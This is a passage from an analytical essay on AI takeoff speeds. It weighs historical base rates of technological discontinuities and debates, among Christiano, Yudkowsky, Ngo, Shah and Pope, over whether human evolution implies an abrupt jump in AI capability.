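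Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and the next year a related material did so above 90. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 a year. Grace says the pattern needs checking, but if it holds, someone who has just seen a jump should expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

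### Nuclear weapons and the telegraph

Explosives are the usual example of a jump. Over about a thousand years, the energy that chemical explosives released per kilogram rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much as TNT. That took about eleven more doublings, which would have needed about 5,500 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses specific historical explosives instead of these round figures and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 with other ways of drawing the trend. It attributes the size of the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies, rather than directly to the chain reaction.

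Nuclear weapons brought no sudden drop in the cost of explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton around 1920, and ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600 for the same energy. An early nuclear bomb cost about $335 million to produce and had the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 per ton. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project among the nine bombs built by 1946 raises that to about $111,000 per ton. An American plan of 2013 implied only about $400 per ton, so nuclear explosives probably did become far cheaper, but over decades. All these figures are rough, and those for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, not the rest of a bomb.

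AI Impacts had a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose a gun were a hundred times more useful if its bullets travelled at just over 500 metres a second instead of just under. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because buyers would pay so much more for the better gun. Christiano's argument is similar, since he also expects people to start investing as soon as an opportunity becomes worthwhile.

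The history of the bomb doesn't fit that explanation, even though the costs do. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that a few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally did not think them possible. Nobody had considered building a weaker one and decided that it was not yet worth the money. Once governments took the possibility seriously, the bomb seemed worth a significant share of national income. So the smooth trend in cost may have been a coincidence. Grace adds that a better measure of cost might not show a smooth trend, because a nuclear attack needed one plane and crew where a conventional one needed many.

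The telegraph shows even more clearly how much the size of a jump depends on the measure. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first cable carried a message of 98 words in 16 hours. For a message of 140 characters, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates a jump of 2,085 years. But at the cable's speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable brought no progress for long documents. It also failed within weeks, and the next working cable came eight years later.

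AI Impacts also tracked the amount of information a line could carry multiplied by the distance it could carry it. Between 1840 and 2015, that measure never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. A historian of communication could therefore call the same period one of the most abrupt on record or one of the smoothest, depending on the measure used.

The intercontinental missile shows that some jumps are predictable. A missile flies most of its route unpowered, so to cross the Atlantic it must reach about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Rockets were improving gradually, but faster than aeroplanes were, so anyone following both trends could have foreseen that the first rocket with enough range would break the speed record by a huge margin. Christiano's advice to watch two curves and estimate when they will cross would have worked here, but it would have predicted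 a jump.

### How far can we trust the count?

The most obvious problem is that AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its survey of suggested cases can't show how common jumps are among technologies in general. AI Impacts says that 32 per cent is at best an upper bound. But it may also have missed some jumps, because it studied certain trends only for short periods.

Grace concluded that jumps are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had previously treated the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that they were rare. Then the team received better suggestions and came across jumps where it had not been looking for them. The 2018 argument started from an "extremely low" rate because of a similar difficulty in finding examples. The later survey removes much of the support for that estimate, though it doesn't show that the rate is high.

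The number of jumps also depends on which measures the survey includes. One pyramid broke three trends in the height of structures, and three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic account for four of the ten main events. A survey with more measures of ocean crossings and fewer of particle accelerators would have found more jumps. Grace therefore gives more weight to the number of events than to the number of jumps, and treats jumps mainly as a fraction of the trends examined. She would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten events.

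Measuring jumps in years is also difficult because technologies often stray from their trends without anything remarkable happening. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by an average percentage plus a random amount, and the next year starts from the new cost. Forecast errors grow with time because the random amounts accumulate and nobody knows the true average exactly. In such a model, whether a result is surprising depends on how it compares with the usual scatter.

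Measuring jumps in years of progress can make equal gains look very different. If one technology improves by 50 per cent in an average year and another by 1 per cent, a good year that adds 12 percentage points to each puts the first about ten weeks ahead of trend and the second eleven years ahead. The second result would count as a discontinuity even if such years were common. AI Impacts' judgement of which jumps are robust is meant to remove cases like this, but it comes from one researcher and not from a statistical test.

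Most of the jumps came after 1800, perhaps because earlier records are so poor. But of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps of more than ten years, seven happened by 1960. Technological progress may have become smoother since then, or trends may have become so steep that a jump of a given number of years is now much harder.

### Could AGI start high on a new measure?

The survey sets aside the first appearance of anything. AI Impacts considers these cases common and mostly uninteresting, but it discusses an argument that they matter for AGI, which it calls "starting high". The first aeroplane did not fly far or fast, but it was about 40 feet wide. Nobody had first built a flying machine an atom wide, or one slightly wider than an albatross. Width is not important in an aeroplane, but if a new technology can start high on an unimportant measure, perhaps it can start high on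 an important one. AGI would be so new that it might be the first thing to score above zero on several measures. And if mature AGI is unusually powerful, the first working version might be too.

AI Impacts replies that if the new measure mattered, some broader and older measure would jump too. For example, if AGI suddenly had an ability that could revolutionise the economy, it would also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have long measured. The survey covers older measures, so it should already include important cases of starting high.

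The reply answers well the claim that such cases lie outside the base rate, but it doesn't show that they are rare. The telegraph, the aeroplane, the missile and the nuclear bomb were each a new kind of thing that overtook an old one and caused a very large jump on an older measure. Together they account for five of the ten main events. Grace lists how often new kinds of things cause jumps as a question for future research. Answering it would require counting all the new kinds of things that caused no jump.

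The aeroplane also shows how a technology can start with low performance, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did in 1903, and still cause a jump. In 1919, the first aeroplane with enough range to compete for the Atlantic record crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. If AGI is the first AI able to do some important job without human help, it may be more like the aeroplane of 1919 than the one of 1903.

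### A sample of fifty technologies

A better way to estimate a base rate is to choose technologies without knowing whether they jumped. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried this in *Added techprior database* (2020), using fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology. The list's editors were not thinking about discontinuities, so they had no reason to favour technologies that had jumped. Sempere recorded whether each technology plausibly had a jump and how big it was. He mostly read only the Wikipedia article, then used his judgement.

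Sempere found 19 technologies with a jump, 13 that might have had one and 18 that probably did not. He called 12 of the actual or possible jumps "big", or 24 per cent of the sample. They include the Wright brothers' aeroplane, wartime radar, cheap aluminium, Gutenberg's printing press and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. He later used the 24 per cent figure to challenge the 5 per cent that kept coming up in a discussion between Christiano, Yudkowsky and others.

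Sempere avoids AI Impacts' selection problem, but his judgements are much looser. He says his interest in discontinuities may lead him to see too many. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of his technologies. He thought seven of them had plausibly had big jumps, while AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of the eight. One of his big jumps is a type of transistor that made integrated circuits possible. This transistor was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor, and computations per dollar kept growing at about the same rate when it appeared.

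The printing press shows why the two surveys differ. Book prices fell sharply after Gutenberg, and Sempere objects that AI Impacts leaves this out of its list of large, robust jumps. AI Impacts replies that prices had apparently fallen by a similar amount not long before, after paper replaced parchment, so the second fall was not unusual in the short record available. It does find that book production began to grow faster, with its doubling time falling from 104 years to 43. Sempere's broader objection is fair, because data on old technologies are poor and requiring clear data will exclude real jumps among them.

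Sempere tried to allow for the difference by guessing that a third of his big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust ones. That would leave 4 technologies out of 50, or 8 per cent. The items in the sample are also very unlike one another, a weakness that no such adjustment can fix. Aviation, robotics, condoms and perpetual motion machines each count as one entry. A broad field contains many technologies and so has more chances to produce a jump, though Sempere found big jumps in 24 per cent of both his broad and his narrow categories.

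### Jumps in the growth of the world economy

Measuring world output avoids having to choose among technologies. As the first section described, Kokotajlo found two doublings of output, both before 3000 BC, that fail Christiano's test because neither came after a doubling that took at most four times as long. The older case, around the beginning of farming, depends on very few data points. At the growth rate of the preceding 15,000 years, an earlier doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, well over the 24,000 that the test allows. Kokotajlo also mentions a case that nearly fails. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

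Two cases in 12,000 years is a low rate per year, but it is roughly one for every ten doublings of the economy, which has doubled fewer than twenty times since farming took over. If AI took the economy through several doublings in a decade, the rate per doubling might be more relevant, although two prehistoric cases are a weak basis for either rate.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) describes the same history as a series of periods of steady growth. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. Growth in each new period is therefore well over a hundred times faster than in the one before. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, output would double every one to three weeks.

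Hanson's model also has a parameter, *a*, for how abruptly each mode takes over. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new, he combines them as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. When *a* is large, total output is close to whichever is larger, so growth switches suddenly to the faster rate. When *a* is close to zero, the change is very slow. Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. He attributes the difference to farming competing with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

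This difference affects whether a transition passes Christiano's test. If a new sector doubled every two weeks and its output added to everything else, it would grow from a negligible share of the economy to nearly all of it within months. The economy would not have doubled over the previous four years, so takeoff would be fast. An even more abrupt transition, like the one to farming, would also fail, though one as gradual as the industrial transition might pass. Hanson doubts that a single AI project could get far ahead of the others, but his growth modes allow a worldwide takeoff that Christiano would call fast.

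This forecast deserves limited weight, partly because it extrapolates from only two changes of mode, or three counting the earlier growth of animal brains. Hanson's data for the time before 10,000 BC consist of two population estimates. In his preferred model, if industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. His simpler model, which adds the modes together, needs an extra one between farming and industry and gives dates from 1963 to 2162. World output has also not come close to doubling every 6.3 years, though Hanson expected the change to industrial growth to be slow. The model fits the past better than a single hyperbola, whose best version would have reached infinite output in 2004, but a good fit to two transitions is weak evidence about whether there will be another.

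### From a count to a prior

To use any of these numbers for AGI, a forecaster has to turn a count into a prior, which is the probability they assign before looking at evidence about AI. That prior depends on what they choose to count.

| What one counts | Rate in the past | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies with a "big" jump (Sempere) | 12 in 50 | 24% at some time in a field's history |
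| The same, after his discount | 4 in 50 | 8% at some time in a field's history |
| Trends with a robust jump of over 100 years (AI Impacts) | 12 in 38 | 32% at some time in a trend's record |
| Years, averaged over those trends | 0.1% a year | about 1% in a decade |
| New readings in those trends | 1.4% each | about 25% over 20 readings |
| Major scientific discoveries since 1900 (Grace) | at least 2 in about 70 | at least 3% per discovery |

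The last row uses Grace's rough estimate that the twentieth century had about 70 discoveries as important as the ones behind nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. AI Impacts did not check most of them for jumps, so the true figure could be higher. Counting only discoveries that immediately gave people a new ability would also raise the figure, because Grace thinks there were far fewer of those.

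Even the yearly rate depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged those rates to get 0.1 per cent. Pooling the years from all the trends instead gives a rate of about 0.02 per cent, mainly because a few trends include thousands of years of poor data.

The first three rows concern jumps at any time in a technology's history, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about a jump during the passage to AGI. One critic of Sempere accepted 24 per cent as a reasonable chance of a big jump somewhere in the history of a field, but thought the chance for AI was much lower given what we know about it. Sempere's rough guess was that AI had a 30 per cent chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it does have one, perhaps a 2 per cent chance of it each year. Together, these give a chance of between 5 and 6 per cent over a decade. Much of the apparent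 gap between 24 per cent and 5 per cent therefore comes from the difference in the period covered.

However, a forecaster worried about AI is watching more than one measure. A sudden advance in hacking, military planning or AI research might be alarming, though one in diagnosing cancer would not be. If ten measures mattered and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a jump in a given decade, the chance of at least one jump would be almost 10 per cent. The true figure would be lower because the measures are not independent, since the same new system could break several trends at once.

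A more serious difficulty is that AI trends are so steep (see the first section) that the historical rates give a prior for a more extreme event than the one people fear. On a measure that doubles every year, a jump of a hundred years' progress would require an improvement of about 10³⁰ times, so a prior for such a jump is almost uninformative. A far smaller jump, too small for AI Impacts to report, might put one laboratory far ahead. Grace leaves open how the sizes of ordinary steps in technology are distributed.

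The counts support a prior of a few per cent for a large jump in a particular decade. For smaller jumps that could still be decisive, they support a higher prior, but one that is hard to specify. The choice of prior strongly affects how much evidence someone who predicts a jump must supply. Evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if a jump is coming as if it is not would raise a prior of 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and a prior of 25 per cent to about 77 per cent.

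## Does the evolution of humans count against gradual progress?

Counts of past technologies leave out the only known case in which general intelligence appeared, the evolution of humans. Yudkowsky has used this case against gradualism since his debate with Hanson in 2008. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives. Their lines separated about seven million years ago, they share about 95 per cent of their genetic material, and their brains have the same basic design.
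2. Their effects on the world differ enormously. Humans build cities and spacecraft, and chimpanzees build nothing comparable.
3. So a small change in the design of a mind can bring a very large change in what it can do.
4. AI developers are also searching among designs for minds, so they may come across a change like this.

Christiano most needs a reason to think that small changes in design usually bring small changes in performance, and this argument, if it works, undermines that reason.

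Neuron counts make the comparison more precise. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* gives about 6.4 billion neurons for macaques, which include the rhesus monkey. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* estimates 28 billion for chimpanzees and about 86 billion for humans. The count therefore rises a little over fourfold from macaque to chimpanzee and about threefold from chimpanzee to human. Alexander rounds both increases to fourfold and points out that the first had rather dull results, while the second led to the conquest of the world. He compares them with the hundredfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. On Yudkowsky's view, developers might repeat that increase several times with modest results and then once with an overwhelming one.

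Comparing total neuron counts across species can be misleading. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the African elephant, three times the human number, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex, the brain's outer layer, has only about a third as many neurons as the human cortex. Comparisons among primates are safer because primate brains share the same proportions. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain follows the usual primate rules and is remarkable mainly for its total number of neurons. Small changes in gene regulation that prolong growth before birth may have contributed to the increase in neurons. This evidence supports the premise that the change in design was small.

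The premise about effects needs qualifying, because the change took seven million years and there were intermediate species. *Homo erectus* probably had language but not mathematics, and it spread over most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. Alexander tries converting the seven million years into AI time. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, seven million years correspond to about one year. An AI at chimpanzee level probably couldn't double world output, so going from there to human level in one year would count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. Alexander calls this comparison forced, and the result depends on the starting point. If we start with the first primates, roughly 60 million years ago, reaching human level takes about eight years.

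### Christiano's reply

Christiano replies that natural selection in chimpanzees did not mainly favour making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could have gone unused for a long time. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to help individuals have more offspring, the abilities could improve very quickly. He adds that selection acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even when their group gains a lot. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named this the changing selection pressures argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

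Suppose an animal's achievement equals its cleverness multiplied by its ability to pass on what it learns. Over millions of years, cleverness rises from 1 to 100, but transmission stays at zero because it brings no extra offspring, so achievement stays at zero too. Then transmission starts to bring extra offspring and quickly rises to 1, and achievement jumps from zero to 100. AI developers who wanted achievement would have raised transmission to 1 at the start, when cleverness was also 1. Achievement would have risen from zero to 1, which few people would have noticed, and then grown along with cleverness.

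Christiano expects general ability to appear early, in weak systems. He argues that if it is very useful, designers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it. Alexander compares evolution to a company that improves its products for years but forgets to have a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would have opened one sooner. The analogy also fits AI Impacts' finding that most of the jumps it identified were in features of products rather than in measures close to what the products were for.

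The reply claims first that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured culture all along, and second that AI developers will not neglect a valuable ability for long and then suddenly discover it. Ngo's critique addresses these claims separately.

### Why do other animals have so little culture?

To test the biological claim, Ngo asks whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture. He gives this a probability of 50 per cent. Chimpanzees, he says, have fairly good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, such as reading emotions. They lack cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can physically form words, have nothing like an early language. Ngo considers three explanations and weights each by how likely it is to be the most important:

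- Advanced culture is not very useful to animals without near-human cognitive and social skills (40 per cent).
- Selection does not directly favour advanced culture in such animals (45 per cent).
- Advanced culture is too complex for such animals to acquire (15 per cent).

Only the lack of selection supports Christiano. If culture is useless or unattainable without other skills, transmission in the example above might have to stay at zero until cleverness reached 80. Achievement would then jump from zero to 80, even if developers had wanted it from the start. Ngo gives these two possibilities a combined weight of 55 per cent, though he calls all his figures very rough.

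There are good reasons why selection might not have favoured culture. A language needs a listener as well as a speaker, so the first animal able to speak gains little. Speakers may also lie, and listeners may take useful information and give nothing in return. But altruism faces similar obstacles and has often evolved anyway, for instance by starting among relatives. Chimpanzees are altruistic in some ways, so Ngo finds it odd that an early form of culture, which would be even more useful, would have failed to emerge. He still gives the most weight to the explanation that selection didn't favour culture, because he can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

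The complexity of cultural skills is harder to judge. Human infants are very good at learning language, and this ability may have depended on earlier selection for general cognitive skills. If so, an important skill could be very hard to add to a mind at one stage and much easier to add later. AI developers might then make little progress on such a skill for years, and a great deal once the other skills were in place.

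### Does copying become useful suddenly?

Ngo thinks that culture might be nearly useless at first, mainly because of work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each animal has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly from the one before, a chain of transmission lasts ten attempts on average, counting the one that fails. At 95 per cent, it lasts twenty. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected length is 1/(1 − *p*).

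| Chance that each copy succeeds | Expected length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

The curve is steep near 100 per cent, but it has no break. Halving the error rate always doubles the length of the chain, so steady improvement in copying gives steady growth. A threshold appears only if new skills build on old ones. A small improvement in copying can then decide whether a culture is lost or accumulates. Suppose each generation invents new skills equal to 7 per cent of the stock it started with. If it also passes on 90 per cent of that stock, the total shrinks by 3 per cent a generation, and after a hundred generations less than a twentieth is left. If it passes on 95 per cent, the total grows by 2 per cent a generation and is more than seven times as large after a hundred.

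Simulations also produce a threshold. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a model of how brains and learning evolve together, populations that already learned from each other evolved large brains under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85 per cent accurate. The threshold was nearly 100 per cent for populations that began by learning alone, which the paper considers the more plausible starting point. The paper cautions that these figures may be exaggerated because its assumptions were deliberately chosen to work against social learning. Other models find a "fitness valley", in which an animal that relies a little on culture has fewer offspring than one that doesn't rely on it at all. The valley is shallower for species that already have more social learning.

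Experiments with people also support the view that copying fidelity matters, but they do not show where any threshold lies. Researchers ask chains of participants to improve objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets, with each participant learning from those before. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or use language, and in larger or partially connected groups. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* explains that poor copying limits a culture because each learner has to reinvent whatever was lost, and nobody has time to reinvent something as complex as a helicopter.

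A reader of Ngo's post objected that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so better copying might add skills to a culture one at a time, even if each becomes teachable quite suddenly. Ngo thought this was a good point and replied that he had only meant to support an intuition, and that accurate copying probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

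The fitness valley doesn't settle the dispute in Ngo's favour, because fitness here means number of offspring. An ability might be useful for building a civilisation even if it left its first owners with fewer surviving children. Developers who wanted a civilisation would then work on the ability even though evolution would not select for it.

### Shah on what selection favours

Rohin Shah made a similar point in the discussion below Ngo's post. He thought simple changes to chimpanzees obviously existed, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise, unless one freak mutation altered fifty things at once. Ngo's question about chimpanzees therefore told him little about takeoff. He thought the important difference was that evolution selected for reproduction, whereas people will select AI systems for usefulness. Even if people were as bad at searching as evolution, Shah would expect continuous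 progress as long as they kept selecting for usefulness.

Shah compared evolution to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity better. Years of physics make the algebra easy, so the physicist's ability in algebra improves quickly while their ability in physics improves steadily. It would be strange to call not learning algebra sooner an oversight, because the physicist was trying to learn physics. Ngo answered that culture is eventually very useful for reproduction, so one can equally say that evolution pursued reproduction badly. Shah agreed that this description was not wrong but did not find it useful for making predictions.

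They came closest to a testable disagreement when Ngo proposed a thought experiment. Breeders start with monkeys and in each generation select those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Ngo asked whether the monkeys' progress would be much more continuous than that of our ancestors. He thought Christiano would say yes. Shah himself said yes, provided the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards no. If Ngo is right, the abruptness of our ancestors' progress comes from the way minds work, and changing the goal of selection would not remove it.

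### Could developers miss something for as long as evolution did?

Ngo also asks whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and he gives this only a 30 per cent chance. He points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after *Perceptrons*, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on their limits. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

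The performance lost by overlooking an idea can grow with computing power. If ideas and computing power can replace each other, steady growth in computing power makes up for missing ideas and smooths progress. But if they multiply each other's effects, a missing idea leaves more and more potential unused. An idea that would have doubled a small system's performance might multiply a large system's performance by twenty. Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved towards this second pattern, because researchers had come to rely less on knowledge of particular tasks and more on methods that exploit computing power.

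Shah found it odd to expect more jumps from less capable researchers. Deeper understanding can also cause jumps, as it did with nuclear weapons. Ngo replied that he had a particular weakness in mind: people are clever enough to find powerful ideas when they look in the right place, but they may look in the wrong place for a long time while the unused potential grows.

Developers may also select for the wrong thing. Shah said he would find Ngo's case much more convincing if someone showed that people were not selecting AI systems for intelligence or early culture. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that they mostly are not, because nobody can measure intelligence directly and developers use narrow substitutes. Ngo gives the example of GPT-3, whose developers trained it on an easily measured task, predicting text, and hoped the skills it acquired would be useful elsewhere. Abilities that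 arise this way could improve as unevenly as a chimpanzee's ability to do science.

Ngo's objection is a good one when applied to individual training runs, but Christiano's claim is about the whole field. Developers may train a model on a substitute, but they also test it on real work, and customers stop paying for systems that don't help them. An animal has to be competent at everything it needs to survive, but people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, as Ngo acknowledges, so a system can be useful without being good at every part of a job. This makes it more likely that AI will become steadily more useful even when particular abilities don't improve steadily.

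A commenter noticed that, on Ngo's figures, there was about an 85 per cent chance that at least one part of Christiano's reply failed. If the two parts are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. Ngo had still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He said that his critique was an answer to an answer to an analogy, and that at each step he became less sure that the argument still bore on AI. The failure of Christiano's reply would not by itself show that AI progress will jump, and how far the human case should move a forecaster's prior is a separate question.

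### What does the case reveal about possible designs?

In his 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky makes an argument that doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. Natural selection works by adding a modest number of genes to a creature whose existing genes already served it well, and this is how it turned something like a chimpanzee into a human. A fairly small addition to an ape's brain can therefore produce a mind able to master metallurgy and nuclear physics, even though the selection was for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans. This is a fact about which designs are possible, and AI developers could come across similar ones.

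Christiano can accept most of this, since he also thinks simple changes to chimpanzees could have had large effects. He and Yudkowsky disagree about when developers will find such changes. In the example of cleverness and transmission, they agree that raising transmission has a huge effect when cleverness is 100, but Christiano expects developers to raise it when cleverness is still 1. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that evolution passed through no creatures with 95 per cent of human generality and a tenth of our impact, because the underlying "cognitive technology" doesn't work that way. Human evolution is poor evidence for this claim, because it followed only one path through the possible designs.

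Yudkowsky concedes that people who select for generality should expect a somewhat different curve. He also finds it very plausible that the first general AI will be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he doubts that it would stay weak for long. Its builders could soon give it a hundred times more computing power, and it might already write code or play Go at a superhuman level, which no early human could do. In terms of the example, cleverness might already be at 80 when transmission arrives, even if transmission arrives early in the history of AI.

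His older explanation of the human case is a cascade, in which one improvement makes the next one easier. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guesses that modelling other animals' minds led to better models of one's own mind, which supported language, which led to politics and so to selection for wit. He admits that nobody can be sure of the order. A cascade can look abrupt even if selection is equally strong throughout, so if AI progress works the same way, AI could improve abruptly without any change in what developers want. But in his own example, what selection favoured did change, because politics rewarded animals for outwitting each other. The cascade is therefore as much a possible cause of the changing pressures Christiano describes as an alternative to them.

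*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* turns Yudkowsky's point into an argument about search. It treats possible designs as positions on a landscape, where height is the ability of the resulting mind. Evolution moves across the landscape in small steps, so if ability rose abruptly, there must be cliffs. Developers looking for the steepest way up may meet these cliffs sooner than evolution did. One commenter replied that evolution may have wandered more or less at random until it began to select for intelligence, and then climbed quickly but continuously. It is hard to tell a cliff from a steep slope in the historical record, and the post itself describes the evidence for a jump as small.

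### Pope on culture and the genetic bottleneck

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, attributes the discontinuity to culture rather than to the individual brain. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that animals learn an enormous amount in their lives but lose nearly all of it when they die. Only genes pass to the next generation, and they change slowly. Humans got around this bottleneck when they began to pass on part of their learning through culture.

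Pope estimates the effect with cautious numbers. If a brain makes two updates a second over a twenty-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn enters their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. He thinks individual brains improved smoothly and that the sudden change came from keeping what people learned.

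Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. To imitate evolution, they would have to train millions of small systems, each with billions of learning steps, then delete them all and make one slight change to the design. Instead, they put most of their computing power into training one large model. They do start each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than earlier ones that reusing the old work would add little. For example, if each model takes ten times the computing power of the last, all the earlier models together took about 11 per cent as much as the newest.

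His account explains why the human jump was so large when the brain changed so little. It also fits the fact that most of the difference between human and chimpanzee achievements arose after human brains had largely stopped changing. But he draws the contrast with other animals too sharply. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* lists chimpanzees, chaffinches, killer whales and several other species that learn techniques from one another. Copying complex skills accurately enough to build on them seems rare outside humans. Humans improved an ability that other animals already had, so one still has to explain why the improvement made such a difference, which is Ngo's question about thresholds again.

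Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AI could speed up AI research, or gather its own training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and he thinks developers should study both directly rather than infer their behaviour from evolution.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

Breeding monkeys for 100,000 years is impractical, but shorter experiments can test part of the biological dispute. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* describes a method in which researchers give one participant's behaviour to the next to learn from. Because the researchers supply the transmission, the method can help show whether cumulative culture needs special mental abilities or arises from transmission itself. If monkeys could build up complex skills under these conditions,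 that would count against the view that culture is too hard for them, but it would not show why their ancestors failed to evolve better transmission.

AI offers better tests because people know much more about what its developers were aiming for. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation of the human jump | What it predicts for AI |
|---|---|
| Evolution did not select for culture (Christiano, Shah) | General ability appears early in weak systems, and abilities that developers pursue grow steadily |
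| Culture needs other abilities first (two of Ngo's explanations) | An ability that developers pursue stalls for years, then rises sharply once its prerequisites exist |
| A small design change produces broad generality (Yudkowsky) | A small change improves performance on many unrelated tasks at once |
| Culture escaped a genetic bottleneck (Pope) | No similar jump, unless AI systems learn a great deal and then lose it |

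The most informative case would be an ability that developers had wanted and measured for years. If it stayed near zero while other abilities improved, then rose abruptly after a small change, Christiano could not explain the jump by a change in selection. A leap in an ability that nobody had been pursuing would be much weaker evidence against him, because it is consistent with his argument.

Developers could then try the same change on older, weaker systems. If it greatly improved those systems too, the field had overlooked something it could have used earlier, as Ngo fears. If it helped only the newest systems, the ability probably depended on other skills, and an earlier search would have found little.

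Yudkowsky and Pope disagree most clearly about training data. Pope sees no reason in human evolution to expect a sudden increase in generality without new data covering the new abilities. Yudkowsky thinks a mind with the right core could handle many areas without being trained in them. If a small design change made a system much better at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks with the same training data, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's reading of the human case. Pope's reading would look more plausible if the range of tasks a system could handle kept growing only as fast as its data.

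## Does a default survive because the evidence against it has been weakened?

Christiano argues that humans rose abruptly because evolution was not selecting for culture, and that AI developers, by contrast, will select for usefulness. If he is right, the human case gives little reason to expect a jump in AI, but that doesn't show that AI will progress smoothly. A forecaster who accepts his explanation goes back to whatever they believed before they considered evolution. Yudkowsky's main complaint about *Takeoff speeds* is that Christiano never defends the belief he goes back to.

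### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two types of "defeaters", which are considerations that take away a person's justification for a belief. As McGrath explains in *Undercutting Defeat*, a rebutting defeater counts against the conclusion itself, while an undercutting defeater counts against the link between the evidence and the conclusion.

Suppose a thermometer in an office reads 30 degrees. If a second thermometer reads 18, that rebuts the belief that the office is hot. If you find that the first thermometer was lying on a radiator, that undercuts its reading but doesn't show that the office is cool. You are left with what you believed before you looked, and in August you might already have believed that the office was hot.

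Christiano's account of evolution and Pope's in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* are both undercutting arguments. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in the abilities of AI. The leap could still happen even if, as Pope's title states, evolution is no evidence for it. Defeat can also be partial, as McGrath notes. A thermometer a metre from the radiator still gives some evidence of the room's temperature.

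*Undercutting Defeat* also reports Scott Sturgeon's claim that undercutting evidence, unlike rebutting evidence, weakens a belief only in combination with beliefs about what that belief is based on. Someone who never looked at the thermometer has no reason to change their belief about the temperature when they learn about the radiator. Similarly, a forecaster who expects a jump because of a theory of how minds work has little reason to change that forecast if Christiano is right about chimpanzees.

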